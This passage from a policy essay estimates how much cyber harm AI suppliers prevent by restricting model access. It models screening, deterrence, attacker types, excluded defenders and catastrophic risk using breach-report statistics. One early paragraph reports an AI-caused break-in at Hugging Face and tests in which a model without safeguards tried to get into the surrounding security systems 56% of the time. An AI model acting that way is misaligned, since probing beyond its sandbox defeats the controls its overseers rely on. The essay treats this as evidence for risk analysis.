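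The criminals' worries about security may be partly that AI companies keep records. If so, monitoring already deters some of them from using hosted models, though running an open-weight model on a private server would remove that worry. Their doubts about effectiveness are probably out of date, because the conversations took place at least eight months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Deterring users also does not prevent attacks that no user intended, such as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski blame OpenAI for reducing the models' safeguards and failing to isolate the test environment. In later tests modelled on the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its normal safeguards tried to get into the surrounding security systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

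### Novices and experts

Experts gain mostly speed from AI. If a model does 80–90% of the work, as in the Chinese campaign, the same team could in principle attack five to ten times as many targets, though time spent checking for invented results would reduce that number. Novices gain an ability they didn't have before, which is a larger change for the individual, but experts may still do more additional harm because they choose better targets and know how to turn stolen data into money.

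Open-weight models have caught up with closed models at about the same rate for both groups. AISI sorts its short cyber tasks into four levels, from those a data analyst might manage to those that need ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier at every level.

Novices are probably the easiest offenders to deter. In the booter research, adverts seemed to affect newcomers most, and hardly any visitors hid their internet addresses. Novices can also live anywhere, including countries with cooperative police. AI may therefore increase the number of capable attackers whom the police can arrest, which would make deterrence more valuable than when serious hacking took years of practice.

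Few novices could pass a restricted tier's checks, so it has little chance to deter them. Anyone who passes and then misuses the model is more likely to be an expert insider such as Williams. Such a person would gain the most uplift, at least until open models catch up, and would usually be within reach of the law. The fear of being caught matters a great deal for this small group, but the Williams case shows that it can fail to deter them.

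Most of the novices an AI supplier could deter are on its general service, trying to get past the safeguards from accounts the company can often trace. Novices have less reason to take that risk as open-weight models improve, but few could run the largest ones at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory even at four bits each, so most novices would have to rent access from a hosting company. Police can still ask that company who the customer was if it keeps records and operates in a cooperating country. A cautious criminal would choose a host elsewhere, but the behavior of booter customers suggests that many novices wouldn't bother.

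## A worked estimate of the harm prevented

The harm a supplier prevents by restricting a model depends on who the attackers are, how much they need that model, how many of them the screening stops, and how many of the rest fear punishment. A short formula can combine these factors, but nobody has measured most of them, so the result is a rough guide to which matter most.

### The formula

Start with all the harm that attackers would do with AI's help in a year if the supplier served everybody. For each class of user, the share of this total that a restriction prevents is

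s × m × [e + (1 − e) × d]

- s is the class's share of all AI-assisted harm.
- m is the part of the class's harm that depends on the restricted model, and so wouldn't happen if the attackers had to use the best alternative.
- e is the chance that screening excludes a would-be attacker of this class.
- d is the fraction of those admitted whom the fear of punishment deters.

Of 100 criminals in safe havens who want to misuse the model, the screening refuses 60 if e is 0.6. If d is 0.05, fear deters two of the 40 who get in, so the restriction stops 62 of the 100 from misusing it. If only 30% of the harm they would have done depended on the model, the restriction prevents 0.3 × 62%, or 18.6%, of that harm. These criminals account for half of all AI-assisted harm in this example, so the restriction prevents 9.3% of the total.

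m depends on how much more the model helps attackers than the best alternative does, and on how often they use it. Suppose safe-haven criminals would do 35% of their AI-assisted harm with the model, and their attacks succeed 65% of the time with it but 10% with the best alternative. Then m is 0.35 × (65 − 10) ÷ 65, or about 0.3.

All the inputs in this table are assumptions.

| Class | s | m | e | d | Prevented by exclusion | Prevented by deterrence |
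|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-haven criminals | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 9.0% | 0.3% |
| State operators | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 2.0% | 0% |
| Reachable criminals | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4.0% | 1.6% |
| Insiders | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0% | 1.3% |
| Total | 1 | | | | 15.0% | 3.2% |

The restriction prevents about 18% of AI-assisted harm, and exclusion accounts for about five-sixths of that. State operators have a lower e than safe-haven criminals because a government can afford a more convincing front company. Insiders have an e of zero because they have already passed the check.

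Even perfect screening would prevent only 30.5% of the harm, because the other 69.5% doesn't depend on the restricted model. Screening would prevent an even smaller share of the harm from all cybercrime. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports IBM's finding that attackers used AI in one in four data breaches in the past year. If those breaches cause average damage, preventing 18% of AI-assisted harm would prevent about 4.5% of the harm from all breaches.

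### Replacing the assumed mix of attackers

Published figures on who attacks whom differ widely because the organisations behind them observe different victims. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) attributes at least 52% of incidents with known motives to extortion or ransomware, and only 4% to espionage alone. Verizon's annual breach study, *2026 DBIR* (2026), covers more than 22,000 breaches and reports state-affiliated attackers in close to 15% of them. Positive Technologies' summary of that study, *Verizon DBIR 2026*, puts organised criminals at 87% of outside attackers.

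Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), based on the security firm's own investigations, classes 41% of the attacker groups active in 2025 as financially motivated and 16% as spies. The share of spies was double the previous year's. In CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025*, which covers attacks on EU institutions and the organisations around them, espionage and "prepositioning" (gaining a foothold for later use) made up a larger share of recorded activity (38%) than cybercrime (30%).

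None of these sources separates criminals in safe havens from those the police can reach, but the World Cybercrime Index allows a crude estimate. Five safe-haven countries had 58% of the top 15 countries' combined score for attacks and extortion, so the next table puts 58% of criminals in safe havens and 42% within reach.

Insiders are harder to estimate. Verizon found deliberate misuse by insiders in just under 4% of breaches, but convenience was a motive in 60% of those cases, as when an employee emails work files home. That leaves roughly 1.5% of breaches with a worse motive, which the table rounds up to 2%. This figure is only a stand-in, because Verizon counts people who abuse their access to the victim's own systems, while the formula is about people who abuse their access to the restricted model. Nobody has published a count of that second group.

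The table counts spies as state operators, rescales each source's criminal and state shares so that they add up to the remaining 98%, and uses the same assumed values of m, e and d.

| Source of the mix | Safe-haven criminals | State operators | Reachable criminals | Insiders | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed | 50% | 25% | 20% | 5% | 18% |
| Microsoft | 53% | 7% | 38% | 2% | 22% |
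| Verizon | 48% | 15% | 35% | 2% | 20% |
| Mandiant (rounded) | 41% | 28% | 30% | 2% | 19% |
| CERT-EU | 25% | 55% | 18% | 2% | 15% |

The share of state operators varies from 7% to 55%, but the total stays between 15% and 22%. Deterrence contributes two to four percentage points in every row. A supplier therefore doesn't need to know the exact mix of attackers to get a usable estimate.

These sources count incidents, groups or observations, but s should measure harm. If each state breach did three times as much damage as any other breach, the total for Verizon's mix would fall from 20% to about 18%. The mix among attackers who use AI may also differ from the mix among all attackers.

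### How much attackers depend on the restricted model

The value of m matters far more, and the evidence suggests it was small until early 2026. Verizon analysed 793 attackers whom Anthropic had acted against between March 2025 and February 2026 for misusing Claude. Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of them as high or critical risks. When the attackers used AI to develop malware, they mostly reproduced well-known techniques. The median technique already appeared in 55 known malicious or hacking programs, and fewer than 2.5% of observations involved a technique with at most one known example. Mandiant similarly concludes that the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 still came from basic human and systemic failures.

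If m were 0.05 for every class, the restriction would prevent only about 3% of AI-assisted harm. But this evidence is a count of rare techniques, so it can't measure what attackers gain from doing familiar things faster and against more victims, and that gain may be large. The data also end before Mythos Preview, so they describe attackers with much weaker models than today's.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) make a more elaborate estimate of AI's effect on cybercrime in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They describe nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. They estimate the yearly damage from each kind by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. They then estimate how these four numbers would change if attackers had AI of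 a given ability, measured by the hardest task it can complete on two hacking benchmarks.

AI available in late 2025 raised the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest proportional increase was in amateur phishing, but the researchers did not find that AI consistently helped either weak or strong attackers more. The assumption that m is twice as high for reachable criminals as for state operators therefore has little support. But if m were 0.3 for every class, the total would be about 17%, so the total depends less on the differences between classes than on the general level of m.

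The increases in harm estimated by Murray and colleagues can't simply replace m. They compare attackers who have AI with attackers who have none, while the formula compares a restricted model with the best alternative, which is often another AI model. The estimates are also very uncertain. For ransomware against small firms, human experts expected increases in harm that could be more than ten times those predicted by language models playing the part of experts. The language models supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, and that advice applies even more to a formula with four inputs per class.

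The value of m also falls over time. If open-weight models catch up after five or six months and the supplier has no more capable model to restrict by then, m is close to zero for the second half of the year. In that case, the restriction prevents roughly 9% of the year's AI-assisted harm instead of 18%.

### Which assumptions matter most

| Change to the assumed values | Harm prevented | Of which deterrence |
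|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 3 points |
| Halve every m | 9% | 2 points |
| Halve every e | 12% | 4 points |
| Halve every d | 17% | 2 points |
| Set every d to zero | 15% | 0 |

Halving every e cuts the total by less than half, because deterrence stops some of the additional would-be attackers who get in. But deterrence recovers only about one of the 7.5 points lost to weaker exclusion.

The table can also help a supplier decide where to spend its effort. Raising e for safe-haven criminals from 0.6 to 0.7 prevents another 1.4% of AI-assisted harm. Raising d by 0.1 prevents another 0.4% for reachable criminals and about 0.25% for insiders. Deterrence may still be the better investment if it is cheap enough. Telling customers that the supplier will report crimes to the police costs much less than uncovering a well-made front company.

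The assumed d of 0.4 for reachable criminals may be too high. It applies to people who passed the screening while planning a crime, and they are probably more determined than the average offender. Some will have used a stolen identity, which keeps the law from tracing them. If half of the whole group can't be traced and feel safe for that reason, d falls to 0.2 and the total drops by 0.8 points.

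### What would make deterrence the larger part

Under these assumptions, deterrence would prevent 6.8% of the harm even if every reachable criminal and insider who gained access were too afraid to misuse the model. Exclusion would prevent 15%.

Deterrence would prevent more harm than exclusion if screening were very poor. If every e fell to 30% of its assumed value, screening would stop only 18% of safe-haven criminals, 12% of state operators and 15% of reachable criminals, and exclusion and deterrence would each prevent about 4.6% of the harm. With any weaker screening, deterrence would be the larger part, but only because the restriction as a whole had become half as effective.

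A different mix of attackers could have the same result, but insiders would have to cause about 36% of AI-assisted harm, seven times the assumed share. That is implausible for cybercrime in general, but it could be true of a particular tool. If a supplier gives a model to a few hundred vetted people, keeps outsiders out, and has no rival offering anything similar, almost all the misuse of that model will come from insiders. Trenchant was in roughly this position with its exploits. For such a supplier, tracing and close supervision matter more than another identity check.

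### Subtracting the cost of excluded defenders

A restriction can prevent attacks and still do net harm, because some of the people it refuses would have used the model for defence. Microsoft (2026) observes in its latest annual report on digital defence that AI speeds up attacks but can also speed up the discovery of threats and the response to them. The net benefit is

H × P − N × b

where H is the AI-assisted harm without the restriction, P is the share prevented, N is the number of honest users refused, and b is the extra harm each of them suffers, or fails to prevent, by using the best alternative.

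Suppose attackers cause 1,000 equally damaging breaches a year in some economy, 250 of them with AI. If the restriction prevents 18% of the AI-assisted breaches, it prevents about 45 a year. Suppose it also denies the model to 20,000 honest organisations, each of which could have used it to cut its yearly chance of a breach from 2% to 1.7%. The restriction then causes 60 breaches a year among these organisations, about 15 more than it prevents.

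If the supplier wrongly refused only 10,000 organisations, the number of breaches caused by those refusals would fall to 30, and the restriction would prevent 15 more breaches than it caused. It would break even at about 15,000 wrongly refused organisations. A rule that refuses whole nationalities can easily exceed that number, as the June 2026 ban might have done had it lasted.

Defenders may gain less from a model than this example assumes, because many already know about more flaws than they can fix. Verizon found that in 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on their systems that the US government lists as known to be exploited by attackers, and the median time for a complete fix was 43 days. An overworked hospital won't become much safer if a model finds it another hundred flaws. It would benefit more from a model that writes and tests the fixes.

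A better free alternative reduces both the harm a restriction prevents and the harm it causes. When open-weight models catch up, attackers no longer need the restricted model, but neither do the defenders whom the supplier refused. A restriction that does net harm in January therefore won't necessarily become worthwhile as the restricted model's lead shrinks.

### Catastrophes, patching and adaptation

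Adding up ordinary breaches leaves out rare catastrophes, which could cause more harm than all of those breaches combined. The human experts in Murray and colleagues' study thought extreme losses likely enough to pull the average above the middle half of their estimates, and they gave such losses more probability when the AI was more capable.

Suppose that serving everybody creates a 1 in 200 chance each year of an attack as damaging as 20,000 ordinary breaches. The expected harm equals 100 breaches a year. If the restriction halves that chance, it prevents harm equal to 50 breaches a year and turns the net loss of 15 into a net gain of 35. But if only state operators could carry out such an attack, the assumed values imply that the restriction prevents just 8% of the expected harm, equal to eight breaches a year, which still leaves a net loss of seven.

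The formula also leaves out what defenders do with the time a restriction gives them. Five or six months is much longer than the median of 43 days for a complete fix, so many organisations would finish in time. Some would not, and an attacker may need only one unfixed case. According to Verizon, 35% of the individual cases of known exploited flaws were still open after four weeks, and about 9% seemed likely to stay open indefinitely.

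Attackers also adapt, and the value of m accounts for those who switch to another AI model but not for those who turn to a different kind of crime. Mandiant found that email phishing fell from 14% of initial break-ins in 2024 to 6% in 2025, while phishing by telephone rose to 11%. Cobalt Strike's main component also dropped to fourth among the malicious programs Mandiant saw most often, after five years in first place. If a third of the prevented harm comes back in some other form, the 18% falls to 12%.
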